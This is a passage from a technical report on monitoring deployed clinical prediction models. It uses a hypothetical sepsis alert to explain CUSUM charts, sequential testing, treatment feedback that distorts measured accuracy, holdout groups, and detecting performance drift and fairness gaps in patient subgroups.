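Without the weights it would be 59 out of 64, or 92%.

The weighted estimate is unbiased but very noisy, because it depends on a handful of missed cases. If the unflagged sample had contained two missed cases instead of five, the estimate would be 90%, and with eight it would be 70%. Either could easily happen by chance. To reduce the noise, the team can pool several months of data or review more charts from patients who scored just below the alert threshold. If nine in ten missed cases are among the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged patients, splitting the 400 reviews equally between those patients and the rest would cut the margin of error in the number of missed cases by about 40%. The team still needs to review some of the lower-scoring patients, because a model that fails in a new way may give septic patients very low scores.

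Dolin and colleagues suggest a related approach, active learning, in which reviewers concentrate on the patients for whom the model's predictions are least certain. This can save a lot of labor. But the weights work only if the team knows each patient's chance of selection and no group's chance is zero.

### Allowing for delay

*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* advises that the length of a silent trial, in which a model runs without anyone seeing its output, should depend on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. The same two factors limit how quickly monitoring can work. If a model predicts readmission within 30 days, a readmission on day three is known that day, but a patient who stays well has no known outcome until day 30. A team that scores the model using only the outcomes known so far will therefore overestimate both the readmission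 rate among recent patients and the model's positive predictive value.

To avoid this, the team can group patients by prediction date and score each group only after the window has closed for everyone in it. The team can also use a substitute outcome that is known sooner. Dolin and colleagues mention using 30-day readmission in place of a 90-day outcome, and warn that the link between a substitute and the real outcome can weaken over time.

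### Control charts and the CUSUM

The *Roadmap* recommends measures that are meaningful to clinicians, such as sensitivity and positive predictive value. Monitoring should also include calibration, which can worsen while AUROC holds steady, as it did in the veterans' hospitals. The team can then plot each measure on a control chart.

Suppose the team reads a simple random sample of 500 charts a month, which will contain about 25 septic patients, and plots the share of those patients the device missed. The normal miss rate is 20%, and the usual upper limit, three standard deviations higher, is 44%. If the true miss rate rises to 35%, each month has only about a one-in-eight chance of crossing that limit, so an alarm takes eight months on average. The chart is slow because each month is compared with the limit separately, so several moderately bad months in a row don't trigger an alarm.

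A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence from one patient to the next. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart for visualisation* sets out the formula for monitoring surgeons. For the sepsis alert, the team chooses the normal miss rate, θ₀, and a higher rate that it wants to detect, θ₁. After each septic patient it calculates

new sum = max(0, old sum + *W*)

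where *W* is ln(θ₁/θ₀) if the device missed the patient and ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)) if it caught the patient. Each *W* measures how much better the higher rate explains that result than the normal rate does. Resetting negative sums to zero prevents a long good spell from building up credit that would hide a later decline.

When the sum is set up to detect a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 35%, each missed case adds ln(0.35/0.20), about 0.56, and each caught case adds ln(0.65/0.80), about −0.21. While the miss rate is 20%, the sum tends to fall and stays near zero. At 35%, it climbs by about 0.06 per case on average (0.35 × 0.56 − 0.65 × 0.21). At that pace, it would reach an alarm level of 3 after roughly 50 cases, but the true average is nearer 37 because the reset to zero cancels some of the downward steps.

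Even if accuracy has not declined, a run of chance errors will eventually push the sum over any fixed level. Raising the level makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of a real decline. The table gives approximate averages.

| Alarm level | Cases between false alarms | Cases to detect a 35% miss rate | Times at 25 cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 21 | False alarm every 4 months, detection in under 1 month |
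| 3 | 380 | 37 | False alarm every 15 months, detection in 1.5 months |
| 4 | 1,150 | 53 | False alarm every 4 years, detection in 2 months |
| 5 | 3,300 | 69 | False alarm every 11 years, detection in 3 months |

Raising the CUSUM threshold from 3 to 5 makes false alarms almost nine times rarer and less than doubles the delay, which seems worthwhile for this hospital. The chart of monthly miss rates has rarer false alarms than any row of the table. A CUSUM with false alarms as rare as the chart's would take about four months to detect the rise, half as long as the chart takes.

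The right alarm level depends on the number of cases. A hospital that confirmed all 500 septic patients each month would get a false alarm about every three weeks at a level of 3. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) makes the same point about hospital quality in general and builds each chart for a chosen probability of a false alarm at a given hospital.

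The choice of θ₁ also matters. At a level of 3, the chart above would need about 130 cases, or five months, to detect a rise to 25%. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring of clinical outcomes*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) used routine birth records to monitor how often newborns were in poor condition five minutes after birth. They designed their chart to detect a smaller change, a 50% rise in the odds. For the sepsis alert, the same rise in odds would take the miss rate from 20% to about 27%.

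### Why repeated looks need sequential tests

A team that runs a conventional test at the 5% level on new patients every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Sequential tests account for this repetition. A CUSUM does so if the team sets its alarm threshold with continual checking in mind. The team can also fix a total false-alarm probability for a period, such as two years, and spread it over that period.

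Other sequential tests cap the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls this anytime validity, because the cap holds however often the team checks the data. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) explains a 2022 version by Podkopaev and Ramdas. After each batch of patients, the team calculates the average error since monitoring began and a lower confidence bound that accounts for all the checks so far. The team raises an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the original error plus a tolerance. This method can also handle outcomes that arrive late, according to *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026).

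The method with the stronger guarantee is slower to detect a late decline because it averages over the whole period. Suppose the miss rate is 20% for two years and then jumps to 35%, and the team tolerates a rise of five percentage points. Even without random noise, the running average would take another 12 months to reach 25%. For a device that may work well for years before something changes, a CUSUM seems the better choice, despite its occasional false alarms.

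*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* describes software that shortens the delay by combining a few human labels with many automated ones. However, its guarantee is approximate, and each batch needs enough human labels, so five missed cases a month would probably be too few.

### The proposal to make hypothesis testing standard

Dolin and colleagues' 2025 position paper proposes that hospitals treat all monitoring as formal hypothesis testing, with stated error rates. It cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA. Hospitals would first test whether the data had changed, then whether performance had fallen. One performance test checks whether accuracy has dropped from its original level by more than a tolerance chosen on clinical grounds. Another checks whether accuracy is below a fixed minimum. For the sepsis alert, that minimum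 could be the 78% floor from the update bounds, so the test applied before release would continue to apply in real use.

Dolin and colleagues reject three alternatives. Models that update themselves continually need frequent labels and are hard to audit. Bayesian methods for detecting a change need reliable prior probabilities, which hospitals rarely have. Conformal methods, which check whether new patients look like a random continuation of the old ones, assume the order of patients does not matter, which is not true of care at a real hospital. This last objection is only partly fair, because Dolin and colleagues' own tests assume that patients within each period are independent, and outbreaks or shared treatment policies can make that false too.

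A formal test makes a team state in advance how large a decline matters, which improves on occasional manual checks. But the proposed test assumes that performance is acceptable and requires evidence to reject that assumption. In a month with 25 septic patients, a test of whether sensitivity is below 75% will detect a fall to 65% only about 23% of the time. Dolin and colleagues say their test of a drop from the original level is useful for demonstrating sustained performance, but a non-significant result on the test as written does not show this, and may only mean that the hospital has too few cases.

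To show that performance has held up, the team would have to reverse the test and assume that sensitivity is 75% or lower unless the data show otherwise. A device with a true sensitivity of 80% would need about 440 cases to pass this test four times out of five. The hypothetical hospital would need more than a year to sample that many, but a manufacturer could pool cases from many hospitals.

No one appears to have replied directly to the proposal. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of heart-ultrasound software, cites it for the 9% figure but does not assess the tests. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, describes the evidence on specific methods as sparse and heterogeneous, so there is little basis for saying which method works best in practice.

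### How treatment spoils the measurement

Dolin and colleagues deliberately leave out the causes of a change in performance, and one possible cause is that the device is working as intended. Suppose the sepsis alerts come early enough for antibiotics to stop half of the flagged infections before they meet the definition of sepsis. Of the 400 patients whom the device correctly flags each month, 200 never develop sepsis, so the reviewers record those correct alerts as false alarms.

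| | Nobody acts on alerts | Treatment prevents half of the flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Patients recorded with sepsis | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Of these, missed | 100 | 100 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 29.6% | 14.8% |
| Sepsis among unflagged patients | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The measured miss rate has risen from 20% to 33%, almost exactly the increase the CUSUM chart is designed to detect. The hospital could respond to the alarm by switching off a device that prevents sepsis in 200 patients a month.

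*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect using a published hospital model with a true AUROC of 0.86. As treatment became more frequent and more effective in the simulation, the measured AUROC fell to 0.24, although the model had not changed. The measured value fell below 0.5, the level of guessing, because treatment removed the cases the model had caught and left mainly the ones it had missed.

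The problem mostly affects predictions of events that treatment can still prevent. If a model finds a cancer on a mammogram, by contrast, treatment does not change the biopsy result.

Treatment decisions can also make predictions look more accurate than they are. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure whose chance of survival a model estimates at 9%. The hospital reserves its heart-lung machines for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient goes without one and dies, and the prediction appears correct.

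van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients this way while its AUROC stays the same or improves. They also show, for a simplified setting, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. If outcomes still match the original predictions, either doctors have not changed whom they treat or the change has made no difference. They criticize FDA's principles for PCCPs because the monitoring in them seems to center on predictive performance.

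The last row of the table, the rate of sepsis among unflagged patients, can help a team tell whether the device is missing more cases. Ansari and colleagues show that treatment prompted by alerts does not affect this rate, as long as the device influences care only through its alerts. If the device had really begun to miss 35% of cases, the rate would have risen from 1.2% to 2.0%. This check is imperfect because the rate also changes with prevalence, and staff may watch patients less closely when there is no alert.

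### Monitoring only untreated patients

One remedy is to use only patients who received no extra treatment, since their outcomes are unaltered. These patients are mostly low-risk, so overall sensitivity or AUROC calculated from them would be misleading. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) propose checking calibration instead, which means testing whether these patients still have the event as often as before at a given predicted risk.

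This works under either of two conditions. One is that, among patients with the same predicted risk and other recorded characteristics, doctors' treatment choices are unrelated to who would have had the event without treatment. That is often doubtful, because doctors notice things that aren't recorded.

The alternative assumption is that the way doctors select patients for treatment stays constant over time. Suppose that 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% would develop sepsis without treatment, but only 25% of the untreated ones do, because doctors treat those who look worse. If the true rate rises to 40% and the five-point gap persists, the rate among untreated patients rises to 35%, which is still too low but reflects the full ten-point increase. In a simulation where doctors' selection changed just as the model's accuracy declined, the method's chance of detecting the decline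 dropped by 30%.

Doctors' trust in the device can also leave too few patients for checking its accuracy. When Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, a decline concentrated in high-risk patients took much longer to detect. They also tested the method on past records of nausea and vomiting after surgery. The CUSUM began to rise in May 2020, after the pandemic had changed both the patients and the use of anti-nausea drugs, but it did not raise an alarm until late that year. The method assumes outcomes are known at once, so a slow chart review would add to the delay.

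### Adjusting for treatment

A team can also reweight the untreated patients to represent all patients, instead of looking only within each level of risk. If patients of a certain kind have a 20% chance of going untreated, each untreated one counts as five. This works only if the records capture everything that affects both treatment and outcome, and if every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. The second condition is less likely to hold the more closely doctors follow the alerts. The team also needs a period after deployment to learn who gets treated before it can start monitoring.

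In their 2023 simulations of a readmission model, Feng and colleagues found that ignoring treatment sometimes gave the fastest detection and sometimes some of the slowest. Of the methods that accounted for treatment, the most powerful checked whether predicted risks had become too extreme in any group of patients. This method needs no weights, but it doesn't produce a familiar measure such as sensitivity.

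Ansari and colleagues estimate how many events the device has prevented and add them back. In terms of patient counts, their corrections amount to

positive predictive value = (recorded cases among flagged patients + prevented cases) / alerts

sensitivity = 1 − missed cases / (recorded cases + prevented cases)

For the invented hospital, these give (200 + 200) / 1,350, or 29.6%, and 1 − 100 / (300 + 200), or 80%, which are the true values. But the 200 cases prevented by treatment are hard to count. The team has to estimate the effect of treatment and how much the device has changed its use, again assuming that the records contain every important influence on both treatment and outcome. If it wrongly estimates 300 prevented cases, the positive predictive value comes out at 37% and sensitivity at 83%, which could hide a real decline.

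The error is smaller where the device adds few treatments. If an intensive care unit is always full, for example, a model can change which patients get a bed but not how many. The method has so far worked in simulations, and it covers only devices that make a single prediction per patient. Many sepsis models would not qualify, because they recalculate a patient's risk throughout the stay.

Adding treatment as a model input can distort the predictions. Sicker patients get more treatment, so the model may associate treatment with worse outcomes and raise the predicted risk of the patients whom treatment has protected.

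### Withholding alerts from some patients

The most direct remedy is to calculate the risk for a random group of patients but not show it to their doctors. These patients' outcomes then reflect ordinary care, so the team needs no model of how doctors choose treatments. The team must still assume that doctors treat these patients as they would have without the device, which may not be true if years of alerts have changed the doctors' habits.

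Withholding alerts harms some of the patients in that group. Suppose the hypothetical hospital withholds alerts from 5% of its patients. That is 500 people a month, 25 of whom would develop sepsis without an alert. The device would have flagged 20 of them, and treatment would have prevented sepsis in ten. The hospital would get enough cases for the CUSUM chart, but its patients would suffer about 120 avoidable cases of a life-threatening illness each year. Ansari and colleagues also worry that withholding alerts becomes harder to defend once they are part of standard care.

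Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, argue that giving every patient a risk score can be less ethical than withholding it from some. If everyone is scored, the hospital may be unable to correct the score properly, leaving every future patient exposed to its errors. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. With 400,000 pregnancies between updates, they estimated that withholding the score from about 10,000 women, or 2.6%, would minimize the total number of cases. Those women would still receive ordinary care.

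Their calculation covers the data needed to rebuild a score, and monitoring alone might need a smaller group. It also adds up cases across the whole population, so it doesn't show whether putting some women at higher risk for the sake of others is fair. The case for withholding alerts is strongest when nobody yet knows whether they help. At that stage, Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares patients' outcomes, not the accuracy of the predictions.

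During a gradual rollout, hospitals still waiting for the alerts can run the device silently to measure its accuracy, and their patients lose nothing they would otherwise have had. This is no longer possible once the rollout ends. When the manufacturer later releases a new version under a PCCP, a hospital can run it silently beside the old one, but doctors will still be treating patients in response to the old version's alerts.

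## Tracking performance in subgroups of patients

Suppose the manufacturer of the hypothetical sepsis alert retrains its model, and sensitivity drops from 80% to 65% in a group that makes up 4% of the hospital's patients. If sepsis is as common in this group as elsewhere, the group has 20 of the 500 monthly cases, and the new version catches 13 of them, down from 16. Overall, the device now catches 397 cases instead of 400, so its sensitivity of 79.4% still meets the 78% bound.

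The new version would still pass if the loss were far larger. If sensitivity stayed the same in all other patients, it would have to fall to 30% in this group before overall sensitivity reached 78%. And if sensitivity improved by just 0.6 percentage points among all other patients, overall sensitivity would not change. FDA wants the tests in a PCCP to keep the device safe and effective "across the intended use populations", but a bound on overall sensitivity cannot ensure this on its own.

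### The cost of checking each group

To catch the drop, the hospital has to measure sensitivity within the group. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 50 septic patients from the group to detect a fall from 80% to 65% four times out of five. At 20 cases a month, collecting 50 takes two and a half months, compared with three days for the hospital as a whole.

These figures hold only if someone determines the outcome for every patient in the group. A team that reads a random sample of 500 charts a month would find about one septic patient from the group in each sample, and would need four years to find enough. It could instead read all 400 of the group's charts each month, but that would leave little time for the other 96% of patients.

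Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If the team tests 20 groups every month at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, at least one false alarm occurs in about 64% of months (1 − 0.95²⁰). The actual rate is usually lower because real groups overlap. A 70-year-old woman, for example, belongs to both an age group and a sex group. Measured sensitivity can also be low by chance in small groups. If 20 separate groups have 20 cases each, and the true sensitivity is 80% in all of them, the chance that at least one has a measured sensitivity of 65% or lower is about 84%.

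If the team uses the Bonferroni correction, as with drift tests, it divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests and tests each group at 0.25%. It then needs about 103 cases to detect the 15-point fall, and collecting them takes five months instead of two and a half.

Dolin and colleagues suggest controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. One method they name, SAFFRON, adjusts the significance level of each new test as results come in. Controlling this rate suits a hospital that responds to an alarm by reading a few more charts, because it can tolerate one in ten alarms being false, but works less well if an alarm means switching the device off.

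Another option is a separate CUSUM chart for each group. With an alarm level of 3, the chart would detect this fall in just under two months, but 20 groups of this size would together produce about one false alarm a month. Raising the level to 5 would reduce false alarms to about one every eight months, but detection would take three and a half months.

### Choosing the groups

Each extra group either slows detection or adds false alarms, so a short list chosen in advance is better than a long one. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes the groups that manufacturers' submissions to FDA usually examine, including those defined by age, sex, race, the scanner and its settings, and disease features such as subtype or lesion size. Manufacturers mostly use these results to label the device. Some studies are large enough to give precise figures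 for each group, but others report wide margins of error, so a hospital may not have a reliable baseline.

Clinical groups can matter as much as demographic ones. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that the Epic sepsis model does worse in populations with higher rates of cancer and chronic illness. A hospital with a large cancer ward would have good reason to track those patients separately.

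Equipment is often the easiest thing to track, because the device or image file usually records it and each scanner handles many patients. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (Ardic and Dinc, 2026) points to the make of CT scanner, the software that reconstructs its images, the type of ECG machine, and the skill of the person performing a heart ultrasound. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses* describes an MRI model for kidney tumors that was less accurate on scanners not made by GE.

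Dividing patients by several characteristics at once quickly leaves some subgroups with few cases, even in a large dataset. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) divided 112,120 chest X-rays by sex, age and diagnosis, and only five X-rays of men aged 80 or over showed pneumonia. The researchers dropped pneumonia and merged everyone over 60 into one group. That was sensible for their purposes, but a monitoring team that did the same could miss a failure among the oldest patients.

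For the hypothetical sepsis alert, a reasonable list of subgroups might include sex, three age bands, the largest racial and ethnic groups, cancer patients, and each hospital building with its own laboratory. The team could check other groups for problems once or twice a year.

### Missing and unreliable records

A hospital can track a group only if its records show who belongs to it. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used five large public collections of chest X-rays, only two of which recorded race. Income is even harder to find. Common substitutes are the patient's type of insurance and the average income or education in their neighborhood, but both put some people in the wrong group.

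Errors in recorded group membership make a real decline look smaller. If a quarter of the patients recorded as members of the 4% group actually belong elsewhere, the group's measured sensitivity falls to about 69% rather than 65%. The team would then need about 87 cases to detect the fall instead of 50.

The team should track patients with no recorded race or ethnicity as a separate group. Some may have been too ill to answer questions on arrival, and leaving the group out could hide a failure among them. The team should also note whether the patient or staff supplied the answer, and watch for changes in the registration form. If a new form moves patients from "unknown" into a named group, sensitivity in that group can change even though the device has not.

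The model's inputs may also be missing more often for some groups than for others. Among surgical patients in Michigan who had filled in questionnaires, a score for physical function was missing for 20% of Black patients and 14% of White patients (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026, *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*). A hospital that already counts missing inputs should also break the count down by group.

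### Missed disease on chest X-rays

The best-known study of subgroup failure in medical imaging is *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021). Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained models on three public collections, separately and combined, totaling 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They measured how often the models reported "no finding" on an X-ray labeled as showing disease.

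In the collection with the most detailed patient records, this happened more often to women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had even higher rates. But in one of the other collections, the rates were highest for men and for patients over 80. The researchers thought small numbers might partly explain this, since the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80.

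In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that the study could not show whether the models were biased. One of their objections was that groups differ in how often they are healthy. In one collection, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had X-rays with no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. With a single threshold for everyone, error rates would differ between these groups even if the model read their images equally well.

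The other objection was about the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. If doctors had missed disease more often in some groups, the test labels would contain the same mistakes, making a model that had learned to copy them look fair and an accurate model look biased. Bernhardt and colleagues did not argue that the models were fair. One of them worked part-time for Kheiron, the maker of Mia, but the argument about labels seems right, and it applies equally to a hospital that scores its device against routine diagnoses. To guard against this, the hospital could have specialists re-read a sample of cases from each group without seeing the original diagnosis.

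In 2025, Yang and colleagues avoided part of the labeling problem by using test images that radiologists had labeled directly. They tested a newer type of model, which learns from images paired with written reports, on 666 X-rays that three other radiologists had also read. For three findings examined in detail, the model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, but its rate of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did. In a Spanish collection, the gap between women and men was more than five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings.

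The comparison with human readers makes the images alone a less likely explanation. However, the 666 X-rays include few patients from combined groups such as Black women, and the model used one threshold per finding for all patients, so the objection about disease rates still has some merit.

### When equal treatment by one measure is unequal by another

That objection reflects a general problem with comparing groups. A hospital might want its sepsis alert to have the same sensitivity, positive predictive value, or calibration in every group. When disease rates differ between groups, equalizing one of these measures can make it impossible to equalize another.

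The table shows an invented model that predicts a risk of either 30% or 2% for every patient and flags those at 30%. The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but more patients in group B are at high risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged patients (30% risk) | 100 | 250 |
| Sepsis among flagged patients | 30 | 75 |
| Sepsis among unflagged patients (2% risk) | 18 | 15 |
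| Share of all patients with sepsis | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 62.5% | 83.3% |
| Specificity | 92.6% | 80.8% |

An alert indicates the same risk of sepsis in both groups, but the device misses more than a third of the cases in group A and only a sixth in group B. To raise sensitivity in group A to 83%, the hospital would have to catch ten more cases among patients with a 2% risk, which would take about 500 extra alerts and cut the group's positive predictive value to under 7%. The hospital could instead equalize sensitivity by silencing a quarter of the alerts in group B, but it would then miss about 19 more septic patients there without helping anyone in group A.

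Conversely, because positive predictive value depends on prevalence, a device with equal sensitivity and specificity in two groups with different disease rates will have different positive predictive values, unless it raises no false alarms. For example, a sepsis alert with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups would have a positive predictive value of 30% in a group where 5% of patients have sepsis and 47% in a group where 10% do.

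Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a disagreement of this kind in their X-ray data. The models missed disease more often in women than in men, but among patients whose X-rays the models called clear, women were less likely than men to be ill. Both results are correct, so someone could make the models appear to disadvantage either sex by choosing which measure to report.

A monitoring plan has to specify its performance measure in advance. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* describes the choice of measure as a policy choice, because the consequences of each kind of error depend on how doctors use the device. Sensitivity is probably the best main measure for a sepsis alert, because a missed case can be fatal. Calibration may matter more for a score that decides who gets a scarce intensive care bed, because patients with the same score should have the same risk.

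Setting a different threshold for each group can equalize some measures, but it requires reliable records of each patient's group and enough patients in each group to set its threshold accurately. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that the number of thresholds also multiplies when a hospital defines groups by several characteristics at once.

AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it can mislead when patients' risks vary more in one group than in another. In the Michigan study, a model predicting long-term opioid use after surgery had an AUROC of 0.93 in Black patients and 0.86 in White patients. Ladhania and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the wider range of risk among the Black patients, because people are easier to rank when their risks are far apart. Among White patients chosen to resemble the Black patients, the AUROC was 0.88 or 0.89. The remaining gap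 was not statistically significant, though this comparison included fewer patients and so had less power to detect a gap. A high AUROC in a group is therefore weak evidence that the model works well for that group.

### How gaps change over time

The X-ray studies measured each model once. Monitoring also has to detect fairness drift, which *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines as performance drift that differs between groups of patients.

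In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) looked for such bias in 1,739,666 operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained three models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, and measured accuracy every quarter for the next ten years. They left one copy of each model unchanged and recalibrated another whenever its overall calibration worsened, which is how hospitals usually maintain a model.

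The gap in accuracy between women and men widened in all three unchanged models. Recalibration returned the gap nearly to its original size in the readmission model, reduced it somewhat in the death model, and made no difference in the pneumonia model. The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. Recalibration improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap between them.

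A gap between groups can also shrink because performance worsens in one of them. In the unchanged pneumonia model, calibration worsened for men and stayed steady for women, which narrowed the gap. Recalibration then helped men more than women, and the gap widened again. A team tracking only the gap would have mistaken the decline for progress and the recalibration for a setback. Teams should therefore compare each group's results with that group's earlier results as well as with those of other groups.

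Some gaps existed from the start. Sensitivity was about 14 percentage points lower in women than in men for readmission and 18 points lower for pneumonia, while specificity was higher. Davis and colleagues note that such gaps are expected when one threshold is used for groups with different outcome rates, and women had fewer complications. The pneumonia figure is also very uncertain, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 34 points, because women made up less than a tenth of the patients. Even this national data set had too few patients from other racial groups to study them by quarter.

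These updates only adjusted the predicted risks. Full retraining can do more damage. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) took a model that predicts whether people have public health insurance, moved it from Nebraska to Louisiana, and retrained it on everyone there. The overall AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.73, but in one subgroup it was 0.42, worse than guessing. The subgroup was small, so that figure is imprecise, and the model was not a medical device. The result still closely resembles the invented sepsis update, which passes its overall test while failing a group.

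### Pooling data across hospitals

The most direct remedy for small numbers is to pool data from several hospitals. Ten hospitals like the hypothetical one would together have 200 septic patients a month from the 4% group, enough to detect the 15-point fall in about a week if it occurred at every hospital.

If the fall occurred at only one of the ten, though, the pooled sensitivity would drop only from 80% to 78.5%. Pooling can also combine data that hospitals record differently. Singh and colleagues studied a model for predicting readmission that lost 6.1% of its accuracy overall, and 15.4% in one subgroup, when it moved from an academic hospital to one serving mainly poorer patients. This happened mainly because the two hospitals had extracted the number of emergency visits differently, and correcting this removed much of the problem.

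### Borrowing information from other groups

A hierarchical model offers a compromise between treating each group separately and lumping them all together. It pulls each group's result towards the overall average, and pulls hardest on the groups with the fewest cases. In its simplest form,

estimate = *w* × group's own sensitivity + (1 − *w*) × overall sensitivity

where *w* is the variance between groups divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to chance in the group's own result. If true sensitivity usually varies between groups with a standard deviation of five percentage points, *w* is about 0.24 for a group with 20 cases.

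*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) explains that this approach is appealing in clinical trials because researchers tend to read too much into the subgroup with the most extreme result. In simulations, borrowing information across subgroups gives smaller errors on average.

Borrowing data from other groups reduces false alarms by pulling extreme results toward the average, but the same adjustment delays true alarms when the device really is performing poorly in a group. Suppose the device catches 13 of a group's 20 cases, or 65%. The model's estimate is 76%, which looks harmless. If sensitivity stays at 65%, the estimate falls to 73% after 50 cases and to 69% after 200 cases, which take ten months to accumulate.

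Some versions limit this effect. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) describes models that borrow less information when groups differ widely, and others that borrow only among groups with similar results. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) applies a similar idea to school test results, which official reports often omit for small ethnic groups. These methods come from trials and education, so a hospital should first try them on its own past data with an artificial failure added.

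*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses regression to estimate an AI system's performance in combined groups from the characteristics that define them, so results for all women and all older patients help to estimate the result for older women. On two public data sets and simulated variants, this was considerably more accurate than calculating each group's result separately. But if the regression only adds up the effects of age and sex, it can miss a failure that affects only older women. Tests of how well the regression fits can reveal this if there are enough cases.

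### Searching for groups nobody thought of

Software can also look for groups of patients for whom a model performs poorly without being given a list of groups to check. Subbaswamy and colleagues, several of whom work at FDA, built a tool that finds the patients for whom a model's expected errors are largest and then describes them with simple rules. They tested it on an imitation of a hospital's early-warning model, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 patient characteristics.

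The model's overall AUROC was 0.986. The search found 13 groups with significantly lower performance. The worst-performing group, 562 patients with both anemia and an unspecified lung disease, had an AUROC of 0.81. Nine of the 13 groups were defined by more than one characteristic, so checking one characteristic at a time would have missed them.

Some of these results may reflect the patients more than the model, as in the Michigan study. Patients who already have sepsis and respiratory failure, another of the 13 groups, are nearly all at high risk, so they are hard to rank by risk. A team should check whether the model overestimates or underestimates their risk before concluding that it performs poorly for them.

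A more thorough search tested all 34,716 combinations of up to two characteristics and flagged 748 of them, including the 13. Many of the 748 covered nearly the same patients, so a person would need a long time to sort through them. In simulations with one planted failing group, the thorough search found it 95% of the time and the faster tool 83% of the time. Neither method can find a failure in a group that is missing from the data.

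Singh and colleagues designed their search to compare two hospitals or two periods. The team first sets the smallest group and the smallest decline that should trigger an alarm. The software uses part of the data to find a suspicious group and the rest to test it, so a chance finding isn't tested on the same data that produced it. Splitting the data lowers statistical power. In simulations with 8,000 records from each setting, the method detected one type of subgroup decline 94% of the time and another only 56% of the time, though the older tests did worse.

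The hypothetical hospital would do better to use such a search to propose groups than to raise alarms. If the search finds that the alert often misses sepsis in patients on dialysis, for example, the team can add that group to its list and measure the alert's sensitivity in dialysis patients seen over the next few months.

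## Responding to an alarm and deciding on the next update

Suppose a CUSUM chart raises an alarm at the hypothetical hospital six weeks after the manufacturer released a retrained version of the sepsis alert. Reviewers estimate that sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 65%. The new version may be worse than the old one, the hospital may have changed, or the measurement may be wrong. Each explanation calls for a different response, and some responses do harm if the explanation is wrong.

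### Finding the cause

The team checks the data feed first, because this is quick and a fault there can look like almost any other problem. The team counts missing and late inputs, compares a few patients' charts with the values the model received, and confirms which version of the model is running. It also checks how it measures performance, since new reviewers, new coding rules or successful treatment can lower measured sensitivity.

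Next, the team works out when the decline began and whether it affects every ward, machine and group of patients. The team can compare the start date with a log of changes at the hospital, such as new laboratory equipment, upgraded records software or revised treatment policies. The device's manufacturer will not know about most of these changes, so the hospital has to keep the log itself.

If the decline began around the time of an update, the most informative test is to run the old and new versions on data from the same recent patients. If the old version catches 80% of the sepsis cases and the new one 65%, the update probably caused the decline. If both catch about 65%, something at the hospital has probably changed. This test is possible only if the manufacturer has kept the old version working and the hospital has stored the inputs.

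*High Time for Pathology AI* advises departments to define warning and stop thresholds in advance, and to consider retraining only after investigating the root cause. A PCCP in which observed drift triggers retraining should therefore require someone to check the new data before the manufacturer trains on them.

### Weighing the risk and choosing a response

At 65% sensitivity, the device misses 75 more septic patients a month than before, or two to three a day. That is serious, but switching the device off could be worse. Suppose again that treatment prevents sepsis in half of the patients the device correctly flags. The device used to prevent 200 cases a month and still prevents about 160, so the drop in sensitivity leads to about 40 more cases a month, and switching the device off would add another 160.

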